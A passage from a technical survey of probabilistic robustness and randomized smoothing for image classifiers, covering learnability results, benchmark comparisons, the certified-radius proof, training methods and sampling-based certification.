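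Probabilistically robust learning can also need fewer training examples than worst-case learning, but not for every family of classifiers. Robey and colleagues constructed a family for which worst-case learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, while probabilistically robust learning does not. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning. Earlier work had shown that it is not enough for worst-case robustness if the learner must return a member of the family, which is called proper learning. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) proved the same for probabilistic robustness at every tolerance ρ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, even with a VC dimension of at most 1.

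Their construction places several inputs far apart and makes every classifier in the family wrong on exactly a share ρ of the perturbations around each of them, which is the most the tolerance allows. Each classifier is also wrong on a small extra share of the perturbations around some of the inputs, and those inputs differ between classifiers. Any extra share, however small, pushes the failure rate above ρ and the loss from 0 to 1, so the family can produce every pattern of losses on these inputs, although it is very simple as a set of classifiers. For any number of training examples, they can build a case in which some member has zero loss but every proper learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of choosing a member that fails on more than an eighth of inputs.

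The sharp threshold at ρ causes the problem. Raman and colleagues proved that if the loss instead changes gradually with the failure rate, choosing the classifier with the lowest average training loss works for every family of finite VC dimension. One such loss is min(q/ρ, 1), which equals the CVaR when the underlying loss counts errors. These results all concern specially built families, so they don't settle how many images a neural network needs.

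### A misclassified input with zero loss

The original objective also ignores the unaltered input, which has probability zero under uniform noise. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) describes this flaw using a classifier for two training points that is wrong in a thin spike containing one of them. The spike fills less than a share ρ of the ball around that point, so the loss is zero even though the classifier gets the point itself wrong. The worst-case loss counts this error because the perturbation set includes the unaltered input.

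Something similar happens in trained networks. In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, a network trained on a one-step attack correctly classified 80.69% of unaltered SVHN images but 85.55% of randomly perturbed ones, so it must have misclassified some images while often classifying their noisy copies correctly. Bungert and colleagues fix the objective by counting an input as a failure if the network misclassifies it or if its failure rate under perturbation exceeds ρ. They also show that changing ρ does not necessarily move solutions of the original problem from ordinary training to adversarial training, although providing that transition was one of the main reasons for proposing the problem.

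### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and concluded that adversarial training usually produces more probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it. Its score covers only images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. This avoids the flaw above, but a network loses no points for the images it misclassifies. Multiplying the score by ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images that are both correctly classified when unaltered and probabilistically robust, and this changes the ranking. The table shows the change for one CIFAR-10 architecture, with ρ = 0.01.

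| Training | Right on unaltered images | Share of those that pass | Share of all images that pass | Right after ten attack steps | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0.01% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0.28% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 41.79% | 61 |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 50.86% | 30 |
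| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 48.22% | 160 |

By the fourth column, plain noise training is the best of the five methods and adversarial training is the worst. The order reverses again for stronger noise. At nearly four times the training radius, the noise-trained network correctly classifies about 66% of perturbed copies across all images, and the adversarially trained network about 80%. So the claim that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness without extra work depends on the denominator and on how well the developer knows the noise.

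CVaR training took twice as long as adversarial training here, although Robey and colleagues presented it as needing much less computation. Its 41.79% accuracy under attack is also misleading, because another standard attack reduced accuracy to zero. AT-PR, the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, finds several adversarial examples for each image and trains on the one with the largest region of errors around it, which explains its long training time.

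The method that Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir propose instead gives less weight to the examples with the highest losses. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks resisted 80.6% of random perturbations at the largest scale they tested, compared with 77.0% after adversarial training. However, its accuracy under attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8%. That is a loss of more than a quarter, though they call it a "nominal decrease" in worst-case robustness.

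### A noisy sensor and a persistent attacker

Suppose a network reads a camera with random noise and has a failure rate of 0.001 at the scene in view. If the camera takes ten readings a second with independent noise, the network makes an error about once every 100 seconds. Taking the majority of three readings lowers the failure rate to about three in a million. For such a system, a worst-case guarantee mostly protects against combinations of pixel changes that will never occur, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level, which is a good argument as long as the real noise resembles the noise in the test.

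Suppose an attacker wants the network to fail and can keep trying. Raman and colleagues call an attacker who draws perturbations at random a "lazy adversary". If the network's failure rate is 0.001, this attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 independent tries. The chance of no success in 10,000 tries is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. Keeping the attacker's chance of success below 1% over 10,000 tries would require a failure rate of about one in a million.

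An attacker who can compute gradients needs far fewer tries, so a low failure rate does not protect against one. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, the failure rate was below 10^(−459), but a single gradient gives the harmful direction for every pixel. The noise-trained network in the table above passed the random test on 94.9% of the images it classified correctly. After ten gradient steps within nearly the same radius, it classified only 0.28% of the test images correctly.

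Robey and colleagues defend the tolerance by arguing that a few rare events cause a disproportionate share of the drawbacks of worst-case robustness. Ignoring those events is a mistake when there is an attacker, because the attacker will select them. Even without an attacker, a worst-case guarantee has the advantage over a probabilistic one that it holds for every distribution of noise within the perturbation set, so it remains valid if the engineers have misjudged which perturbations are common.

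## What a low loss under random noise proves at one input

A network that handles random noise well can still fail under attack. However, randomized smoothing combines the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an input into a second classifier, whose prediction provably stays the same within some l2 distance of the input. The method works for any network because the proof depends only on the noise distribution and how often the network predicts each class. A low enough loss under the noise guarantees a minimum value for that l2 distance.

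### Two smoothed classifiers

Let F_c(x) be the probability that the base network, meaning the trained network itself, gives class c at input x. Let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. There are two common ways to build a smoothed classifier from F:

- The majority vote returns the class that the base network predicts most often for x + η. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
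- The averaged-probability classifier returns the class with the highest mean of F_c(x + η) over the noise.

The majority vote and the averaged-probability classifier can disagree because only the average takes the network's confidence into account. In a problem with two classes, if the base network gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on 60% of the noisy copies and 0.99 on the other 40%, the correct class gets only 40% of the votes and the majority vote is wrong. The average probability of the correct class is about 0.67, so the averaged-probability classifier is right.

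For a real network, programs can only estimate these probabilities from samples, which is why the certificates hold only with high probability.

### The smoothed loss

The smoothed loss at an input x with correct label y is the cross-entropy averaged over the noise:

L = mean over η of −ln F_y(x + η).

It is easy to confuse with the loss of the smoothed classifier, which takes the average first and the logarithm second:

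−ln (mean over η of F_y(x + η)).

In the example above, the smoothed loss is 0.48 and the loss of the averaged-probability classifier is 0.41. The gap can be much larger. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on half of the noisy copies and 0.01 on the other half, the two losses are 2.31 and 0.69.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, show that the difference matters for attacks. To fool the smoothed classifier, an attacker should look for a nearby input that maximises the second expression. Maximising the smoothed loss means looking for an adversarial example that still fools the base network after noise is added, and Cohen and colleagues had found such attacks ineffective. One likely reason is that the logarithm gives too much weight to changes in probabilities that are already small.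 Lowering F_y from 0.01 to 0.0001 on one noisy copy adds 4.6 to that copy's loss but barely changes the average probability.

Despite its name, label smoothing is unrelated to smoothing with random noise. It replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class with, say, 90%, and divides the remaining 10% among the other classes. It adds no noise to the input, so a low loss under label smoothing does not imply the guarantees below.

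### The half-space proof

Suppose the base network returns class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and p_A is above 1/2. An attacker then replaces x with x + δ, where δ has l2 length r. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred at x + δ, and A may get fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out how many votes it can lose in the worst case, over all base networks with the same p_A at x:

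1. Let S be the set of points that the base network assigns to A. All that is known about S is that the original Gaussian gives it probability p_A.
2. At any point z, the density of the shifted Gaussian divided by that of the original one is exp((δ·(z − x) − r²/2)/σ²). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.
3. The set that loses the most probability therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These form a half-space with a flat edge at right angles to δ. Any other set with the same p_A contains points with higher ratios in place of some of these, so it keeps more probability after the shift. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.
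4. The edge of this half-space is a distance σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x, but only σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r from x + δ. Class A thus keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
5. This share is above 1/2, so that A still wins the vote, whenever r is below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, for example, R is 0.64. After a perturbation of length 0.5, A still gets at least 61% of the votes.

If there are more than two classes, an upper bound p_B on the share of every other class can give a larger radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ from p_A alone. This formula can also certify a class that has less than half of the votes.

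The simpler radius, σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), equals the half-space formula −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) from Ford and colleagues' work on errors in noise when the error rate μ is 1 − p_A. The formula only roughly describes where the base network's nearest error lies, but it is a proven lower limit on the distance to the nearest change in the majority vote's prediction.

Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. According to Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind using results from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. At p_A = 0.99, Lecuyer and colleagues' formula gives a radius of 0.55σ, whereas σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33σ.

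No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can certify a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than the radius, Cohen and colleagues construct a base network that has the same vote shares at x but whose majority vote changes under that perturbation. If the base network is a linear classifier with two classes, the majority vote always matches its prediction, and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary for every σ. The linear model with 3,072 inputs and a margin of 4 therefore gets a certified radius of 1.44. This is consistent with the successful attack on it, because changing every input value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 size of 1.74, which is larger than the certified radius.

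For other networks, the true robust radius of the vote can be far larger than the certified one. In one dimension with σ = 1, suppose a base network returns the wrong class between −0.61 and 0.61 and the correct class everywhere else. At x = 0 the correct class gets 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But the wrong class gets at most 46% of the votes at any input, so the vote is correct everywhere and its true robust radius is unlimited.

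The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, and prove that doubling an image's width and height allows σ and the certified radius to double. Part of this gain is only apparent, since a fixed change to every pixel also has twice the l2 norm in the larger image.

### The theorem as a limit on slope

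Salman and colleagues prove the same radius with a different argument that also covers averaged probabilities. Let h be any function of the input with values between 0 and 1, and let h̄(x) be the mean of h(x + η) over the noise η. Then Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most r/σ when x moves by a distance r.

To recover the theorem about votes, let h be 1 where the base network predicts A and 0 elsewhere. The value of Φ⁻¹(h̄) starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and has to fall to zero before A can lose its majority, so the input has to move by at least σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). If h is instead F_A, the probability that the network gives class A, the same argument shows that the averaged-probability classifier keeps its prediction within

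R = σ Φ⁻¹(q), where q is the mean of F_A(x + η) and is above 1/2.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, state this result as a theorem, in the form that also uses the runner-up class.

The proof considers very small moves from x. Among all functions h with a given average at x, the one whose average changes fastest in a given direction is again a half-space, where h is 1 on one side of a flat edge and 0 on the other. For a half-space, Φ⁻¹(h̄) is a straight line with slope 1/σ in that direction, and for any other h it is no steeper. Salman and colleagues also give a simpler bound on the slope of h̄ itself, without Φ⁻¹, but it never certifies a radius above 0.63σ, even if the vote is unanimous.

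### From the smoothed loss to a radius

The theorem needs a lower bound on a probability, and a low smoothed loss provides one. For the averaged-probability classifier, it comes from Jensen's inequality. Because the curve of −ln is convex, the mean of −ln F_y is at least −ln of the mean of F_y. The loss of the averaged-probability classifier is therefore never more than L, so the mean probability of the correct class is at least exp(−L). If L is below ln 2, or 0.693, this is above 1/2, and the classifier returns the correct class everywhere within

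σ Φ⁻¹(exp(−L)).

For the majority vote, the earlier bound from Markov's inequality is enough. The base network gets at most a share L/ln 2 of the noisy copies wrong, so the correct class gets at least 1 − L/ln 2 of the votes. This is above 1/2 only if L is below half of ln 2, or 0.347. In that case, the vote is correct everywhere within

σ Φ⁻¹(1 − L/ln 2).

| Smoothed loss L | Mean probability of the correct class, at least | Radius for averaged probabilities | Share of votes for the correct class, at least | Radius for the majority vote |
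|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 2.33σ | 0.986 | 2.19σ |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 1.66σ | 0.928 | 1.46σ |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.31σ | 0.856 | 1.06σ |
| 0.3 | 0.741 | 0.65σ | 0.567 | 0.17σ |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.27σ | 0.279 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.497 | none | 0 | none |

Large radii require very small losses. For averaged probabilities, a radius of 3σ requires a smoothed loss of at most 0.00135, and 4σ requires at most 0.00003.

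The majority vote needs a lower threshold than the averaged probabilities do. In the earlier example, where the vote was wrong and the averaged probabilities were right, the smoothed loss was 0.48, which lies between the two thresholds. The certified radius for the vote is also the largest that L alone can guarantee. For a base network that is almost certain of the correct class on one side of a flat boundary and barely prefers another class on the other side, errors have a loss just above ln 2 and everything else has almost none, so both Markov's inequality and the half-space argument are exact.

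For averaged probabilities, the true robust radius is always larger than the formula gives. The formula relies on Jensen's inequality, which is exact only if F_y is the same on every noisy copy, and on the half-space argument, which is exact only if F_y jumps from 1 to 0. No network with a finite loss above zero meets both conditions.

Because the loss depends on the correct label, these radii certify that the prediction is correct as well as constant, but computing them requires a labelled input. For an unlabelled input, a program instead counts the network's predictions on noisy copies and certifies the most common class, even if it is wrong.

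### No guarantee for the base network

This guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base network. In the earlier example, the image has 3,072 values, σ is 0.1, and the noise lands in a tiny ball of errors 0.02 away with a probability below 10^(−7,000). If the network's loss is 0.05 outside the ball and 1,000 inside it, the ball adds less than 10^(−6,996) to the smoothed loss, which stays at 0.05 for all practical purposes. The averaged-probability classifier is correct everywhere within 0.166 of the image, but the base network fails 0.02 away.

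The base network can even be wrong at the image itself. In the one-dimensional example, it returns the wrong class at x = 0, while the vote is right everywhere. An error that occupies almost none of the surrounding space doesn't change the result of a vote over thousands of noisy copies. This is why the smoothed classifier is robust to such errors and why its certificate doesn't rule them out in the base network.

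A developer who computes a certificate for the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network therefore has no guarantee. Deploying the smoothed classifier means running the base network many times for each prediction. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, classifying each image from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy.

### Large radii with high losses

A low smoothed loss is sufficient for a certificate but not necessary, because a few very wrong answers can dominate the loss while each counts as only one vote. If the base network is right with near certainty on 99 of 100 noisy copies and has a loss of 100 on the other, the smoothed loss is at least 1, well above both thresholds. Yet p_A is 0.99, so the vote has a certified radius of 2.33σ. The averaged-probability classifier has almost the same radius, because its average is also about 0.99.

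A network can also have a high loss because it is never confident. In the earlier ten-class case, a probability of 0.4 for the correct class, with the rest spread evenly, gave a loss of 0.92. If a network gives these probabilities on every possible input, the vote is always unanimous and the robust radius is unlimited. The formula that includes the runner-up, applied to the averaged probabilities, still certifies a radius of 0.62σ.

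Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, argue that the best base network for a majority vote doesn't need confidence close to 1, so a training method that pushes confidence up rules out many good solutions. A high smoothed loss therefore doesn't prove that the smoothed classifier is fragile. Its robustness has to be judged from the base network's votes.

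### From one input to a dataset

Training reduces the mean of L over the training inputs. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this mean the perturbed risk in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, and warn that it is unclear whether minimising it produces a smoothed classifier with a large certified radius. The derivation above partly answers this, because Markov's inequality limits how many inputs can have a large L.

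Suppose the mean is 0.1. Then, as calculated earlier for the ordinary loss, at least 85.6% of the inputs have a loss below ln 2, so the averaged-probability classifier has a positive certified radius on them. A radius of σ requires a smoothed loss below −ln Φ(1), or 0.173, which at least 42% of the inputs must have. A radius of 2σ requires a smoothed loss below 0.023, which a mean of 0.1 does not guarantee for any input. For the majority vote, the guaranteed shares are 71% for a positive radius, 9% for σ and none for 2σ.

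Very different networks can have this mean loss. If every input has a smoothed loss of 0.1, this argument certifies a radius of 1.31σ at each one, so no input reaches 2σ. If 10% of the inputs have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss near zero, about 90% have very large certified radii and the others may have no certificate. The mean would have to be 0.0023 or less to guarantee a radius of 2σ on at least 90% of the inputs.

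These guarantees concern the inputs used to compute the mean loss. A low mean smoothed loss on the training set may not carry over to new images, since Ford and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 network did far worse on noisy test images than on noisy training images. None of the guarantees apply if the mean is computed on images without added noise.

### Training on noisy copies

The simplest way to lower the smoothed loss is noise augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image every time the network trains on it. Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks this way, usually with the same σ as in the vote. In high dimensions, noisy images are so unlike ordinary ones that there is little reason to expect a network trained only on ordinary images to classify noisy ones correctly. When Cohen and colleagues kept the vote's σ at 0.50 and varied the training noise,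 a mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to be worse than too much.

The goal of the method is to maximize the sum, over the training images, of the logarithm of the base network's probability of classifying a noisy copy correctly. Whether a copy is classified correctly gives no gradient, so the softmax probability of the correct class replaces this outcome. The objective becomes the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, each averaged over the noise. By Jensen's inequality, this sum is at least minus the sum of the smoothed losses, so reducing those losses raises a lower bound on the objective.

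A smoothed loss below the threshold guarantees a radius, without any approximation. But Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that minimising the losses will maximise the objective is too strong, because raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. For example, one network might give the correct class a probability of 0.7 on every noisy copy of an image, while another gives it 0.999 on 95% of the copies and has a loss of 20 on the rest. The first network has a lower smoothed loss (0.36 compared with 1.00) but a smaller certified radius for averaged probabilities (0.52σ compared with 1.64σ).

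Every radius is a multiple of σ, so more noise gives a larger radius for the same smoothed loss. But more noise also makes images harder to recognise, which raises the smoothed loss. The table shows the certified accuracy of the majority vote on CIFAR-10 in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% |
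| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% |

Increasing σ from 0.25 to 0.50 lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 by 7 points. Accuracy at all these radii was lower at σ = 1.00 than at σ = 0.50.

The smoothed loss can also serve to choose or weight training examples. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On Multi-Head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, define it for one input as

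(1/m) × the sum of the cross-entropy at x + δ_i over m random draws δ_1, …, δ_m,

which is a sample estimate of L. They argue that images with larger certified radii should have lower smoothed losses, and they show this pattern for a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25. On a batch of images with radii of at most 0.2, accuracy varied between less than 65% and more than 75% over ten draws of noise, while images with larger radii gave much steadier results.

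This link between loss and radius was observed in one network, and only half of it holds in general. Jensen's inequality proves that a low L forces a large radius, but a large radius does not force a low L, as the network with a loss of 100 on one copy in 100 shows. Fang and colleagues need only the observed pattern, because they use the smoothed loss to set weights in training and not to certify anything. Their network has several output heads, each a classifier. Each head gives full weight to images with a smoothed loss below a threshold and less weight to harder ones, and the next head trains with these weights.

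Training on the average loss over random noise removes rare errors slowly. If the base network fails on 0.2% of the noisy copies of an image throughout training, and each of 150 passes through the data uses one copy, there is a 74% chance that training never includes one of these failures. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, therefore treat images differently according to the network's accuracy on a few noisy copies. If the network gets all of them right, the program searches near each draw for noise that gives a higher loss, and trains on the worst case it finds. If the network gets some wrong, the program trains mainly on the copies with the lowest losses. This second rule deliberately leaves the smoothed loss high on ambiguous images, because forcing the network to fit every noisy copy of them may reduce its accuracy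 elsewhere.

### Training aimed at the radius

Other methods use more than the smoothed loss at the original image. SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, is adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. For each training image, it draws a few noise samples and uses gradient steps to search within an l2 distance ε for a perturbed image that maximises the loss of the averaged-probability classifier. It then adds the same noise samples to the perturbed image and updates the network to reduce the cross-entropy on these noisy copies, which reduces the smoothed loss at the perturbed image.

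The attack can miss the point in the ball with the lowest average probability, so training alone does not certify a radius. If the attack always found that point, a smoothed loss L below ln 2 there would guarantee a radius of at least ε + σ Φ⁻¹(exp(−L)) for the averaged-probability classifier. The actual certificates come after training, from applying Cohen and colleagues' theorem to the votes of the finished network. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Attacking the base network during training, instead of the smoothed classifier, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, with or without added noise.

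MACER, from Zhai and colleagues, includes the certified radius in the training objective and needs no adversarial attacks. It uses averaged probabilities instead of votes, because a sampled vote count, like an error count, gives no gradient. Its objective is the loss of the averaged-probability classifier plus a penalty on correctly classified images whose certified radius is below a target. The target also keeps training stable, since the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as a probability approaches 1. Restricting the penalty to correctly classified images matters too, because a network that is confidently wrong also has a large radius. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the radius without reference to the label, training was unstable and could settle on bad solutions.

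Jeong and Shin add a consistency term to the smoothed loss. The term is the average cross-entropy between the network's prediction on each noisy copy and its mean prediction over all the copies, and two copies per image are enough in practice. If the prediction is the same on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and the radius is unlimited. This term doesn't involve the label either, so its weight has to be moderate. With a very large weight, their networks often gave the same answer to every input, which earned them the largest radius the certification procedure could return but made them no more accurate than guessing.

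Jeong and Shin compared these methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set with σ = 0.50. The table gives certified accuracy for the majority vote. For SmoothAdv, they used the best of the many networks Salman and colleagues had released for this σ.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 hours |
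| Noise augmentation with consistency term | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 8.7 hours |
| SmoothAdv | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 hours |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 hours |

Zhai and colleagues had reported 53% for MACER at a radius of 0.5. Jeong and Shin attribute such differences to the earlier test's use of only 500 consecutive images.

All four networks use the same architecture, noise and certification theorem. Noise augmentation, which reduces only the mean smoothed loss, gave the highest ordinary accuracy but by far the lowest certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 or more. At σ = 0.50, a radius of 1.0 requires the correct class to win about 97.7% of the votes, and 1.5 requires about 99.9%. The other methods put more emphasis on the last few per cent of noisy copies, but they lose some ordinary accuracy and take two to five times as long to train.

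## When a certificate obtained by sampling is valid

The radius theorem takes the top-class probability p_A as given, but for a real network a program can only estimate it by running the base network on noisy copies of the input and counting the predictions. The counts are random, so a sample can overestimate p_A and suggest a radius that is too large. A valid certificate needs a lower bound on p_A that holds with a stated probability, and noise that has the distribution assumed in the proof.

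### From vote counts to a radius

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. It takes a noise level σ and an accepted probability of error α, which they set to 0.001.

1. Guess the class. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Draw fresh noise. Run the network on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A. Call this number k.
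3. Bound p_A from below. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the smallest vote share at which k or more votes for A would still have a probability of at least α.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

For any input, the chance that CERTIFY returns a radius within which the smoothed classifier's prediction changes is at most α. A bad guess in step 1 doesn't weaken this guarantee, because a class without a majority will almost always fail in step 4. The guarantee does depend on the fresh noise in step 2. If two classes each had exactly half of the true votes and the program used the same draws to pick the winner and compute the bound, either class could get ahead by luck, and the chance of a false certificate would double.

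If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A, the lower bound is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if p_A were known to be 0.99. If only 100 copies are sampled and 99 are classified as A, the bound drops to 0.911 and the radius to 1.35σ.

CERTIFY bounds the share of every other class by 1 − p_A, so it needs only one confidence bound. The formula that uses the runner-up's share needs more. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to earlier papers that split α into two parts, one for the top class and one for the runner-up. The runner-up isn't known in advance, so with C classes each bound needs an error chance of α/C, which is one in a million for ImageNet's thousand classes when α = 0.001. The paper uses the first batch of draws to merge the unlikely classes into a few groups, so that fewer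 bounds share α.

### Why a logged training loss is not enough

There are three reasons the training log can't serve as the certificate, even though training with noise already produces a loss on noisy copies and a low smoothed loss implies a radius.

The training log contains few noisy draws per image. With one noisy copy of each image in each of 150 passes through the data, even 150 unanimous predictions would support a certified radius of only 1.70σ. The weights also changed between these predictions, so they don't come from a single network.

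A confidence bound assumes that the network was fixed before the noise was drawn. Noise draws used in training violate this assumption because the weights were fitted to them. Training figures can also be very misleading. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network was nearly perfect on noisy training images but much worse on noisy test images.

Fresh draws on a finished network would fix both problems but not the third, which is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. A network's loss could be 0.01 on all noisy copies except one in ten million, where it is 100 million. The true smoothed loss would then be about 10, but a sample of 100,000 draws would have a 99% chance of missing every bad copy and averaging 0.01. More draws don't help in general, because the bad copies could always be rarer and their losses larger. Without a further assumption about the losses, no finite sample gives an upper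 bound on their mean.

The remedy is to average the probability of the correct class, exp(−loss), which always lies between 0 and 1. In this example, the rare bad copies barely change that average. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid lower bound for the averaged-probability classifier: with a chance of at least 1 − α, the true mean is no less than the sample mean minus

√(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, this margin is 0.0059. It is the same however much the probabilities vary, so the certified radius cannot exceed 2.52σ. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the sample variance and give a tighter margin when the probabilities vary little. If every draw gives a probability of 1, the usual version certifies a radius of 3.57σ. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies a still tighter method to certified radii.

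### The sampling budget

Even a perfect record has a limited value. If all n draws return class A, the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n), and the radius is

σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Draws, all for class A | Largest radius at α = 0.001 | Largest radius at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.13σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.21σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.99σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.64σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 4.19σ |

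This explains why published curves of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero at some radius. A classifier that returns A everywhere has an unlimited robust radius, but 100,000 draws certify a radius of only 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues state that certifying 4σ takes about 100,000 draws, but the formula gives 218,000.

The draws are slow to compute. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, CERTIFY took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that many of these draws are unnecessary, since ten may be enough to see that an image has no chance of being certified. It is a worse problem if 100,000 draws turn out to be slightly too few, because the program cannot simply add more and test again when the first test has already used the whole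 allowed error probability.

Voráček's solution is a confidence sequence, a bound that stays valid after every draw, so the program can stop at any time. One version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of p_A, the program starts with one unit of money and bets on the votes in a game that would be fair if that value were the true one. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 0.001, so the program can discard any value whose game reaches that amount. To decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiable at a radius of 0.5, this version needed 531 draws on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At a radius of 2.0, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623.

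### ImageNet since 2019

The baseline for ImageNet was Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. They measured it on 500 images, so it estimates accuracy on the full test set with an uncertainty of about four percentage points. This uncertainty is separate from the chance that any given certificate is wrong.

Later methods keep the sampling and change the base network or the noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists 50.1% at this radius for an ensemble of networks and 58.9% for UCAN, a 2025 method whose noise is stronger in some input dimensions than in others. At a radius of 1.0, UCAN reached 50.1%, compared with 37% in 2019.

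Pretrained models brought a larger gain. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% at a radius of 0.5 by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, which removes the noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows this design with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a randomized one, and the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

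### Noise chosen separately for each input

One noise level σ rarely suits all images. An image far from any class boundary could tolerate strong noise and receive a large certified radius, while others can be recognised only under weak noise. Several methods therefore choose σ for each input. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) show that many of the resulting certificates lack a valid proof.

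The proof compares the votes at x with those at x + δ and assumes the same σ at both. In high dimensions, a small difference in σ makes the two sets of noisy copies easy to tell apart. For CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9. Consider a base network that returns A for points more than 26 away from x and B for all others. At x, with σ = 0.5, practically every vote is for A, and CERTIFY would usually return a radius of 1.9. A neighbour 0.1 away is within that radius, but if it uses σ = 0.45, practically every vote there is for B.

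Súkeník and colleagues calculate how much σ can vary between inputs. If p_A is 0.999 on CIFAR-10, no proof based on vote shares can cover a neighbour whose σ is below 95.3% of the value at x, however close the neighbour is. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%.

Their fix limits how fast the logarithm of σ can change with distance and computes the radius from the worst σ that any neighbour could have. The resulting certificate is sound, and the method eased some of the problems of constant noise in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they say the choice of σ still needs improvement. However, σ can vary so little under this limit that much of the original appeal of varying it is lost.

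### Rounding errors and discarded copies

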